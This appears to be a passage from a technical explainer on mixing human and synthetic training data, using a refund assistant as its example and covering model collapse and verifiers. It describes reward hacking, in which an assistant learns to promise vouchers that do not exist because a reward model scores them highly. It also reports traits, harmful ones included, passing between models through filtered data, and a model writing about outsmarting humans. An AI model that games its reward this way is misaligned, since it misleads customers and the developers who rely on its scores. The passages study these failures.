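With 25 staff decisions, $v$ is 4 squared euros. If the bias is 1 euro, the best weight on the human average is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20. If a shift raises the bias to 5 euros, the best weight rises to 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86. A company that kept the old weight of 0.20 after the shift would have a squared error of about 16, four times what it would have had using only the human average.

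The rule assumes that the staff's decisions are correct and that their claims are a random sample from the target distribution. It also assumes that the errors of the two averages are independent, which fails if the assistant trained on the same 25 decisions. The company has to know the size of the bias but not its direction, because if it knew both, it could subtract the bias. The rule covers one average at a time, so late pizzas and bruised fruit each need their own $m$, $s$ and $b$.

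### When the bias comes from the same few samples

In practice, the company doesn't know $b$. It could estimate the bias as the difference between the two averages, but this difference also includes the chance error in the staff's average, so the squared difference is $b^2 + v$ on average. With a true bias of 1 euro and 25 decisions, this is 5 instead of 1, and the company would usually give the human average too much weight.

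The table shows the expected squared error for 25 staff decisions, assuming normally distributed errors. In the last row, the company uses the squared difference in place of $b^2$.

| Method | Bias of 1 euro | Bias of 5 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Assistant alone | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Best weight, bias known | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Weight estimated from the same 25 decisions | 2.2 | 5.0 |

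When the weight is estimated, the combination is less accurate than the assistant alone if the bias is small, and less accurate than the staff alone if the bias is large. It protects the company from the worst outcome, an error of 25. But when estimating a single average, no method of choosing the weight from these 25 decisions can be more accurate than the staff's average at every size of bias.

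The company therefore needs other evidence about the bias, which can come from earlier months under the same rule or from having staff and the assistant decide the same claims. If their amounts correlate at 0.9, as in the earlier example of paired decisions, 25 claims are enough to estimate the bias with a standard error of 0.9 euros instead of 2. Pairing also shows the direction of the bias, so the company can correct it rather than just give the assistant less weight.

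### Stale human data as a biased source

After a concept shift, old human decisions are also biased. Suppose last year's 10,000 decisions on next-day claims are on average 5 euros too generous under the 24-hour rule. Their average then has a squared error of about 25. If individual decisions have a variance of 100, the average of 100/25 = 4 fresh decisions is just as accurate. Another 10,000 outdated decisions would barely reduce the error, because they have the same bias.

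If the errors of several sources are unrelated, the best weights are proportional to one divided by each source's squared error. For example, 25 fresh staff decisions (squared error 4), the outdated decisions (25) and an assistant with the new rule in its prompt and a bias of 1 euro (1) would get weights of 19%, 3% and 78%. But the assistant originally learned from the old decisions, so it probably errs in the same direction as they do. In that case, the best weight for the old decisions may be zero.

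The company should make this calculation separately for each type of claim. If only one claim in ten falls between 24 and 48 hours, the bias in the overall average is half a euro. The old decisions are then worth almost 400 fresh ones for estimating that average, but still only four for the claims affected by the new rule.

Outdated labels are also one reason researchers study training schemes that use fresh human data each round. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, mention both drift and legal duties to discard old data as reasons.

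### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the old decisions are still correct but come in the wrong proportions. *Importance weighting* corrects the proportions by giving each old example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

If a kind of claim is now three times as common as before, each old example of it gets three times the weight. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights when they are known and every situation that occurs in the new data was possible in the old data. The second condition is needed because weighting old examples cannot make up for claims that nobody has ever decided.

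A developer often has to estimate the weights, and can use the classifier from the two-sample test to do so. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of old and new claims, and it gives a probability $c$ that a claim is new, the estimated weight for that claim is $c/(1-c)$. As $c$ approaches 1, the weight becomes very large and very sensitive to small errors in $c$.

Large weights also mean that the result depends on few examples. The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted examples would give the same accuracy:

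$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a small pilot left the company with 10 grocery claims among 1,000 old decisions, and groceries now make up 80% of claims. Each old grocery decision gets a weight of 0.80/0.01 = 80, and each meal decision a weight of 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2. The weights add up to 1,000, of which the 10 grocery decisions account for 800. The effective sample size is

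$$\frac{1000^2}{10\times 80^2 + 990\times 0.2^2} \approx 16$$

One careless decision among those ten could noticeably change the result. Another thousand old meal decisions would leave the effective sample size at 16, but ten new grocery decisions would raise it to 31.

Developers sometimes cap the weights to reduce this dependence. A cap of 20 would raise the effective sample size to 40, but groceries would then make up only half of the weighted claims. The cap reduces variance but adds bias. Importance weighting also doesn't help with concept shift, because changing the weight of an outdated decision doesn't correct it.

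### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the assistant's decisions on many claims and corrects them with a small sample that staff have also decided. Let $f(X)$ be the assistant's refund for claim $X$ and $Y$ the correct refund. The company has $n$ claims with both, and $N$ further claims with only the assistant's refund. Angelopoulos and colleagues' estimate of the average refund is

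$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the assistant's average, and its expected value is the true average plus the assistant's bias. The second term measures that bias on the claims with staff decisions. Subtracting it makes the estimate unbiased, however inaccurate the assistant is.

The two terms come from separate claims, so their variances add up:

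$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_{f-Y}$ is the standard deviation of the assistant's errors and $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of its refunds. If $N$ is very large, the second term disappears. With 100 staff decisions and errors that vary by half as much as the refunds themselves, the variance is

$$\frac{(0.5s)^2}{100} = \frac{0.25\,s^2}{100} = \frac{s^2}{400}$$

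This is the variance of 400 staff decisions on their own, so the assistant's decisions have saved the company 300.

For example, suppose the assistant's refunds average 14.00 euros on 10,000 claims. On 100 claims that staff also decided, it pays an average of 1.20 euros too much, so the corrected estimate is 12.80 euros. With a standard deviation of 10 euros for refunds and 5 euros for errors, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.00 euro, compared with ±1.96 euros for the 100 staff decisions alone.

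A constant bias doesn't matter. If the assistant overpaid every claim by exactly 5 euros, a few pairs would be enough to correct it. But the method saves little when errors are erratic, even if they average out to zero.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real datasets by hiding most of the labels, and counted how many labels it took to reach a statistically significant finding. For a question about protein structure, they needed 316 labels with the model's predictions and 799 without. For the share of spiral galaxies, they needed 189 instead of 449. The reduction was smaller for gene expression, from 900 to 764. In a census example with covariate shift, they used importance weights and needed 177 labels instead of 282. In all these examples, treating the predictions as true labels gave an interval that missed the true value.

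#### When the predictions are poor

If the assistant's errors vary more than the refunds do, the correction adds more noise than the predictions remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a factor $\lambda$ that determines how much the estimate relies on the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation, writes the estimate in a form equivalent to

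$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. When $N$ is very large, the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance of the estimate is the covariance of $Y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$. The variance is then $(1-\rho^2)s^2/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and model decisions.

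At a correlation of 0.9, 100 labels then give an estimate as precise as about 526 labels would give on their own. At 0.3, they are equivalent to only 110, but under the original method they would be equivalent to 71 if the assistant's refunds vary as much as the staff's. With only a few dozen labels, the estimate of $\lambda$ is noisy, so the gain may be smaller.

All of these methods need fresh labels from the target distribution, on claims that the assistant hasn't trained on. Correcting the assistant with approvals made under the old 48-hour rule would move it towards that rule.

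#### From estimating to training

Prediction-powered inference estimates quantities such as an average refund or a regression coefficient. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend it to fitting a model. Their training loss is the loss on all the model-generated labels, plus the loss on the human labels, minus the loss on the model-generated labels for the claims that humans labeled. In expectation, this equals the loss on correct labels.

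This works well for simple models with few parameters. But a large language model could memorise the 100 claims and make the assistant's original answers to them less and less likely. The subtracted loss would then grow without limit, so the total would keep falling even if the model's decisions on other claims got no better. Developers who train large models therefore usually mix human and model data directly, and have to decide how much of each to use.

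### Shares of synthetic text in pre-training

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, have published the largest of the studies discussed here. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of text. The natural text came from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

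- web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English;
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers;
- new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

The researchers first compared mixtures with 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% synthetic text, measuring the loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other kinds of English text. Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on the original web text. But a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. The mixture with 33% textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while the mixture with 67% remained worse.

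About 400 more models were used to test the shares in finer steps. For Wikipedia-style rewriting, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The listed grid has no values between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is a rough estimate at best.

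A training mix may be able to include a larger share of rewritten pages than of model-written textbooks, because the model only changed the wording of the pages but also supplied the content of the textbooks. The refund company could expect a similar difference between using a model to tidy the wording of staff replies and using it to invent claims and decide them.

A stronger generator didn't necessarily help. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was better than text from a 3-billion one, but text from the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion model's, and for Wikipedia-style rewriting it was worse. Closeness to the test data didn't explain the results either, since the mixtures did better than plain web text, whose word frequencies were closest to those of the test sets.

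These shares don't apply directly to self-training. Kang and colleagues trained each model only once, used synthetic text written by a separate model, and kept the target fixed. They judged the models mainly by loss.

### The golden ratio

Repeated rounds are the subject of He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*. In their set-up, each round brings $n$ fresh human examples and $m$ examples from the previous model, and the developer discards everything older. The next estimate gives the human examples a total weight of $w$ and the generated ones $1-w$. If $k = n/m$, and the squared error $E_t$ is measured relative to that of a model trained on one round of human data, then

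$$E_t = (1-w)^2 E_{t-1} + w^2 + (1-w)^2 k$$

The first term is the error inherited from the previous model, and the other two are the chance errors in the human and generated samples. In the long run, the error settles at

$$E_\infty = \frac{w^2+(1-w)^2k}{2w-w^2}, \quad\text{which is smallest at}\quad w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}$$

With equal amounts of human and generated data, $w^*$ is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The smallest error also equals $w^*$, so the loop does better than a model that uses only the latest human data. Pooling the two kinds of data gives the human examples a weight equal to their share of the total, which is too low.

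| Human to generated examples | Human share of the data | Best human weight | Error when pooled | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 62% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 27% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Weighting therefore matters most when human data are scarce. It also depends on good provenance records.

Generated examples help here because the previous model retains some information from the human data that the developer has discarded. He and colleagues attribute the remaining error to not keeping the old data. The developer should keep that data if it can and the target is stable. Training on just two rounds of human data, with no generated examples, would give an error of 0.5, lower than the 0.62 from the golden ratio.

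Their analysis covers Gaussian distributions, a common class of regression models, and simple frequency counts. Garg and colleagues extend it to linear regression with more parameters than examples, which is closer to how neural networks operate. The golden ratio still gives the best weight if the model fits its training data exactly. With ridge regression, which penalises large parameters, the best weight varies with the data but is at least one half in the cases they analyse.

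All these results assume a fixed target, so a concept shift changes the calculation. The average in each round mixes the correct new value with the previous model's value, so a fraction $1-w$ of the old bias remains after each round. With a weight of 0.62, a bias of 5 euros falls to about 0.3 euros after three rounds. With a weight of 0.095, the best one for a ratio of 1 to 100, it is still 1.8 euros after ten rounds. A weight that is ideal for a stable target can therefore make the assistant very slow to learn a new rule. After a known change, the company should raise the human weight for the affected claims and lower it again once tests no longer show a bias.

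### A guarantee that demands too much

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study what ratio of human to synthetic data guarantees that a loop stays near a stable distribution. In their setup, each round adds both kinds of data to a growing pool in a fixed ratio $\mu$.

Earlier work measured closeness by ordinary Euclidean distance, which can mislead when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over half of 10,000 outcomes and another over the other half. They never produce the same outcome, yet the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance instead:

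$$d(p,q) = \arccos\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\right)$$

For two distributions with no outcomes in common, this is always $\pi/2$, its largest possible value.

In the theorem, the required ratio of human to generated examples, $\mu$, depends on $\delta$, the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. If the model learns its data perfectly and samples at temperature 1, the theorem requires $\mu > 2/\delta^2$. An assistant that should approve 10% of claims would need more than 200 human decisions for each of its own. With $n$ possible outcomes, $\delta$ is at most $1/n$, so $\mu$ must exceed $2n^2$, which for 1,000 outcomes is two million human examples per generated one.

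Marchi and colleagues call this a minimum, but the theorem only shows that such a ratio is enough. It doesn't show that a loop with less human data fails. In fact, their own equation for the case of perfect learning and temperature 1 simplifies to

$$\dot\theta = \mu(\theta_0-\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's distribution and $\theta_0$ the human one. This converges to the human distribution for any $\mu$ above zero. The theorem is still useful as a warning that an apparently small distance can hide a large difference, but a company can't use its ratio to plan a budget.

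### Why no single percentage carries over

The studies give very different answers, partly because "share" means different things in them.

| Study and setting | Best share or weight of human data |
|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, rewritten web pages | about 70% of the text |
| Kang and colleagues, textbooks in small runs | often above 95% of the text |
| He and colleagues, equal amounts each round | weight of 62% |
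| He and colleagues, ten generated examples per human one | weight of 27% |
| Garg and colleagues, ridge regression | weight of at least 50% |

According to the theory in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), the best weight on synthetic data is about zero when a fixed source produces flawed synthetic labels.

The bias-against-variance rule explains much of this disagreement. With the assistant's bias fixed at 0.1$s$, the best human weight rises from 20% with 25 human decisions to 80% with 400. As the number of human decisions grows without limit, the best human weight approaches 100% for any bias above zero.

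Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, find a similar pattern for kernel regression, a method that fits smooth curves. As the share of synthetic data rises, the error falls and then rises, and the best share depends on how far the generator is from the truth. If the generator is perfect, more synthetic data always help. Otherwise, the best number of synthetic examples grows more slowly than the number of human ones, roughly as that number raised to a power of 0.75 to 0.78. With 16 times as many human examples, the company should use only eight or nine times as many synthetic ones. This result comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, but a mix of human and synthetic data also worked best in experiments on small photographs and brain scans.

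Shidani and colleagues also consider the case where the human data come from the old distribution and the synthetic data from the new one. They show theoretically that carefully mixing the two can then reduce the harm from the shift. A rule such as "always use at least 70% human data" could therefore be a mistake if most of the human data are out of date.

A developer is better off testing a few weights than copying a percentage. The company could train versions of the assistant with human weights of 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%, and compare them on new staff decisions that none of them trained on. Small differences between neighbouring weights are probably noise. Kang and colleagues found little difference between 33% and 67% for rewritten pages, so a rough choice may be good enough.

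### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose the company can pay for 1,000 staff decisions after the refund window shrinks. It should start with the test set, because the test result determines how useful the other decisions will be. If staff and the assistant both decide the same 200 random claims, and their amounts correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the assistant's estimated overall bias is about 0.3 euros. The company can also use these 200 staff decisions to correct the assistant's average refund through prediction-powered inference, as long as it keeps them out of training.

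If allergy complaints make up 1% of all claims, a random sample of 200 will include only about two, which is too few to measure the assistant's error rate on them reliably. The company has to select such rare claims deliberately. By the same calculation as for missing claim types, 60 allergy complaints without an error show that the assistant's error rate on them is below 5%, and about 300 show that it is below 1%. These extra claims need a lower weight in any overall average, or allergy complaints would count far too much.

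For training, the first few decisions on each type of claim help most. The best human weight $b^2/(b^2+v)$ is also the fraction of the assistant's squared error that an optimal combination removes. With a bias of 5 euros, 25 decisions remove 86% of the error, and 75 more remove only another 10 percentage points. With a bias of 1 euro, 25 decisions remove 20%. So the company should spread its training decisions over all the claim types with a large bias instead of completing one type at a time, prioritizing those that are common or costly to get wrong. A language model learns more than an average, so these fractions are only a guide to where decisions are likely to help.

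One possible division is the following.

| Use | Staff decisions |
|---|---|
| Test set of random claims | 200 |
| Tests of three rare types, 60 claims each | 180 |
| Training on 20 claim types with a large bias, 25 claims each | 500 |
| Reserve | 120 |

If the first test finds a bias of half a euro or less, the company would need at least 400 human decisions per claim type to match the assistant's own average, so it could move most of the training budget to rare cases. If the assistant fails on allergy complaints, the company needs human decisions on other allergy complaints for training, because the 60 in the test can't be used for that. The reserve pays for 25 decisions on each of four or five claim types when the rule next changes.

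## When an outside check can replace a demonstration

Staff decisions take a lot of work because someone has to work out every answer. Checking an answer often takes less work, and sometimes a program can do it. For example, a program can check the refund window by comparing the time of the complaint with the time of delivery. When the window shrinks from 48 hours to 24, an engineer changes one number in that program, whereas staff would have to review every old decision on a next-day complaint. The assistant can then attempt each claim several times, and the company can train it on the attempts that pass.

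The assistant writes all the training answers in this arrangement, but the verdicts add information it lacked. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much a verdict can add. They trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers per matrix. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%.

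### Learners that pass their teachers

The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so a program can check the results of its own games without error or human help. The original AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, left out the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. It then trained the network to predict the search's chosen move and the game's winner, which made the next search stronger. Starting from only the rules, it won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo version that had defeated a champion. The network design had also changed, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human data. But a program that only imitated experts would have had no way to get so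 far ahead of them.

David Silver and Richard Sutton discuss learning from experience in their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect AI in general to move beyond learning solely from human data and to learn from its own interactions and observations, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton. How far AI can do this will depend on how many tasks have a check as reliable as the rules of Go.

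Many programming problems have an outside check, because a computer can run the code. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model sets its own coding problems. It writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, the input from the program and output, or the program from example inputs and outputs. Python checks the solution. The model also earns a reward for each problem it poses, based on its success rate $\bar r$ over several attempts. The reward is $1-\bar r$, or zero if every attempt fails, so hard but solvable problems earn the most.

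The table compares this self-play with training on 57,000 human-curated mathematics problems. The scores are averages over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-play | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
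| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-play | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Human-curated problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that self-play scored 50.4, above the best earlier result of 48.6, but those two models had different starting points. From the same starting point, training on human-curated problems scored 1.8 points higher than self-play. It also scored higher on Llama-3.1-8B, by 20.5 to 19.2. Self-play thus came close to training on human-curated problems without clearly surpassing it, which is still impressive for a method that used no such problems. Neither approach used demonstrations of how to solve the problems.

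Later work extends the idea. *CompassPlay* (2026) improves on Absolute Zero's averages by rewarding problems that move the solver in the same direction as a reference objective. On formal proofs, the model learned to copy the example problems in its prompt, and a novelty bonus reduced the copying. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent creates and repairs bugs in real software repositories. The agent outperformed baselines trained on human data, though the paper calls its results early. Setting up the checks can take a lot of human work. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which extends self-play to longer tasks, mentions a project whose data took five months of human effort to generate.

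### The arithmetic of a filter

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose the assistant gets 30% of a difficult type of claim right, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so 270 of the 340 accepted answers, or 79%, are right.

Suppose a shift raises the false acceptance rate to 40%, perhaps because nobody has updated part of the verifier for the new rule. The verifier still accepts 270 right answers but now also accepts 280 wrong ones, so only 49% of the answers it accepts are right. It also accepts 55% of all answers instead of 34%, so someone watching only the acceptance rate might think the assistant had improved.

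In general, if the generator is right with probability $r$, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, then

$$\text{share right after filtering} = \frac{a r}{a r + b(1-r)}$$

The same filter does much better with a better generator.

| Generator's accuracy | Share right at 10% false acceptance | Share right at 40% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
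| 30% | 79% | 49% |
| 80% | 97% | 90% |

Human demonstrations contain errors too. If staff get a share $e$ of these claims wrong, the filtered answers are more accurate when

$$b < a\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}$$

If staff get 5% of claims wrong, the filtered set is at least as accurate as their decisions only if the verifier accepts at most 2% of the wrong answers from a generator that is right 30% of the time, or at most 19% from one that is right 80% of the time. In the original example, the filtered set is more accurate than staff decisions only if staff get more than 21% of claims wrong. After the shift, that threshold rises to 51%.

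The company can estimate $e$ by having two people decide the same claims separately. If each errs independently 5% of the time and there are only two possible answers, they will disagree on about 9.5% of claims. This method doesn't detect mistakes that both people make, such as applying the old rule.

Outdated demonstrations, however, would be worse training data for next-day claims than even the degraded filter's output, which is 49% right. Last year's staff approved 90% of these claims, but only 10% should be approved under the new rule, so at least 80% of their decisions are now wrong.

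The type of error matters as well as the rate. Careless mistakes by staff tend to be scattered, while a verifier's false acceptances often have a common cause. If all 280 wrong answers approve claims made after 24 hours, the assistant will learn to approve such claims.

### Verification and collapse

Unfiltered training on model output can degrade a model, and Feng and colleagues studied how good a verifier has to be to prevent this. Their theorem covers tasks with two possible answers, unlimited generated data and a verifier that judges each example independently. The generator's error rate has a threshold of

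$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

The new model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below the threshold, and learns the exact opposite of the right answers if it is above. The threshold is 0.90 with the original verifier but 0.69 after the shift, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time is now just above it.

The threshold is where half of the accepted answers are right, because with only two possible answers and unlimited data, a model can learn whichever is more common. The example is extreme, since its generator is right less often than a coin toss would be. With many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if it makes up less than half of the accepted answers, provided the errors differ from each other. Accuracy also changes less abruptly when data is finite.

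Feng and colleagues tested the idea on the eigenvalue model, which they had trained on 200,000 examples. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They then let some wrong answers through at random. The new model started to beat the original at a threshold of about 0.65, where the verifier accepts all right answers and about 54% of wrong ones, so even a poor check was useful.

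They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise every article in the collection. Training on the best eighth of its summaries gave better results than training on all the human ones. However, the check selected the summaries that shared the most words with the human versions, so it relied on a human summary of every article. The experiment is therefore evidence that selection helps, but not that it can be done without people.

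When Llama-3 made the selection instead, the results were about the same as with random selection and worse than with Llama-2's own selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. A model that produces better answers isn't necessarily a better judge of another model's answers, so the company has to measure $a$ and $b$ for the generator it uses.

### Where repeated filtering leads

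A single round of filtering can improve a model even if the verifier is slightly biased. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examine what happens when a developer repeats the process. Their theory covers linear regression, where a model learns weights $\theta$ to predict a number $y$ from a situation $x$. The verifier has its own estimate of the weights, $\theta_c$, and accepts an answer if it lies close enough to its prediction:

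$$|y-x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\|+\sigma_c$$

$r$ determines how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for normal variation. Filtering removes answers far from the verifier's prediction, which reduces the model's chance error but pulls the model towards $\theta_c$. The first round helps if the reduction in chance error outweighs the verifier's bias.

Over many rounds, the model converges to $\theta_c$, provided the number of accepted examples per round keeps growing. Apart from chance errors, its distance to $\theta_c$ shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

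Suppose the correct average refund is 10.00 euros, the assistant's average starts at 9.50, and the verifier scores an average of 11.00 highest. If each round reduces the distance to 11.00 by 30%, the average moves to 9.95, then 10.27, then 10.49. The first round removes most of the error, but by the third round the error is about as large as it was at the start, and it eventually approaches twice that size. If the company stopped testing after the first round, it would conclude that the loop worked. After a concept shift, an outdated verifier would likewise move the assistant back towards the old rule, even if the assistant had started with the new one.

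Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image generator that started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. A second network, the verifier, was trained on 60,000 real pictures and selected the most realistic tenth of the generated images for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator's FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 pictures. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed. The verifier was trained on 120 times as many real pictures as the generator started with, so real data still accounted indirectly for much of the improvement.

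*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter trained to pull the model towards an estimate from examples labelled as good. In theory, this prevents collapse without requiring ever-larger samples, but the method targets simple families of distributions. The labels also have to be up to date, because they determine what the model is pulled towards.

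### Over-optimising a learned reward

Many tasks have no exact check, so developers often train a *reward model* to score each answer by predicting how people would judge it. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary answers and still give high scores to a few bad ones. The more intensively a developer searches for high-scoring answers, the more likely they are to find those bad ones, a problem called *over-optimisation*.

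Suppose the true quality of the assistant's replies follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model measures it perfectly, except that it gives the top score to any reply that promises an extra voucher. The assistant makes this promise in 1% of replies, and those replies have a true quality of −2 because the company doesn't offer vouchers. The company generates several replies per claim and trains the assistant on the one with the highest score.

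| Replies to choose from | Chance that the winner promises a voucher | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −2.00 |

The reward model's score rises at every step, so it gives no warning. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect with far fewer replies per claim, because each update makes high-scoring replies more common. The assistant may also start producing replies unlike any the reward model trained on. This policy-induced shift for the verifier can happen even if the customers and the rules stay the same.

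Yi and colleagues cite theory by Ferbach and colleagues in which repeatedly selecting outputs by a reward makes a model produce only the highest-scoring ones and lose its diversity. The company can limit over-optimisation by choosing among fewer candidates, keeping the model close to its starting point, and stopping when human ratings no longer rise with the score. Knowing when to stop requires fresh human ratings throughout training.

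### What filtering leaves behind

A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers overall may accept far fewer of the unusual ones. Suppose allergy complaints make up 1% of the right answers, and the verifier accepts them only a third as often as the others. If each new version of the assistant reproduces the proportions in its training data, the share of allergy complaints falls to about 0.33% after one round and 0.04% after three. Yi and colleagues suspect that their generator stopped improving partly because their verifier had this type of bias, against the kinds of image that are harder to generate. Choosing the best tenth for each digit prevented easy digits from crowding out hard ones, and the company could set a quota for each type of claim in the same way.

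A quota doesn't make the rare answers more accurate, though. If the assistant answers only 5% of allergy complaints correctly, then just 32% of the answers the original verifier accepts for those complaints are correct. Human demonstrations are probably worth their cost here, even if filtering works well for everything else.

Filtering can also leave unwanted traits in data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model acquired the trait. The same effect occurred with code and written reasoning, and with harmful traits.

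In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a model trained on another model's outputs picked up that model's traits, even when the outputs seemed unrelated to them. This happened when both models came from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. Cloud and colleagues also prove that, if two networks start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first network's outputs moves the second towards the first, whatever the inputs are. Self-training usually involves a shared base model, because the generator and the learner are versions of the same model. A verifier that checks refund decisions one at a time would miss the problem, because no single decision looks suspicious. A company training a refund assistant this way would have to test its behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after training, or generate the data with a different base model. Text that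 people write without a model doesn't carry this risk.

A verifier may also leave much of a model's output unchecked. In Absolute Zero, Python checked the model's answers but not the reasoning before them, and the paper reports that the Llama version occasionally wrote worrying passages, including one about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

### Training with no outside check

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, the data-free method from the first section, the model checks its answers only for consistency, so the method is a good test of whether a model needs an outside check. Sick and colleagues compared it with methods that use more human data. The table gives average scores for the small model Gemma 4 E2B on three benchmarks without written reasoning and four with it.

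| Training | Human questions | Human answers | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 38.3 | 58.4 |
| R-Zero, self-play with reinforcement learning | No | No | 41.8 | 61.6 |
| On-Policy Self-Training | No | No | 45.6 | 63.0 |
| Self-distillation with own answers | Yes | No | 44.6 | 61.4 |
| SFT | Yes | Yes | 43.8 | 62.2 |
| Self-distillation with reference answers | Yes | Yes | 46.6 | 62.8 |

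On-Policy Self-Training beat supervised fine-tuning on human-curated data in both settings. It roughly matched self-distillation with reference answers when the model could reason, where the 0.2-point lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. Human data remained clearly better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where self-distillation with reference answers reached 85.3%, compared with 80.9% for On-Policy Self-Training.

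The model probably already had much of the knowledge behind these gains. The largest gain, from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, occurred when the model had to answer without reasoning. With reasoning, the model scored 69.9% before self-training, which added only 1.2 points. So self-training seems to have helped the model use some of its existing ability without reasoning first.

In this form of self-distillation, the teacher copy of the model sees the generated reasoning and answer as a hint, and most of the gain depends on the hint's content. The gain on MMLU was 10.2 points with these hints, 3.1 without hints, and 2.7 with hints from other questions on the same topic. The model wrote the hints itself, so they added no outside knowledge.

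Wrong answers did less harm than in SFT. With the filters off, replacing 75% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the score from 42.7% to 40.8%, about the same as with no hints. SFT on the same corrupted data fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below the untrained model's score. Sick and colleagues explain that the teacher can rely on its existing knowledge when a hint seems implausible.

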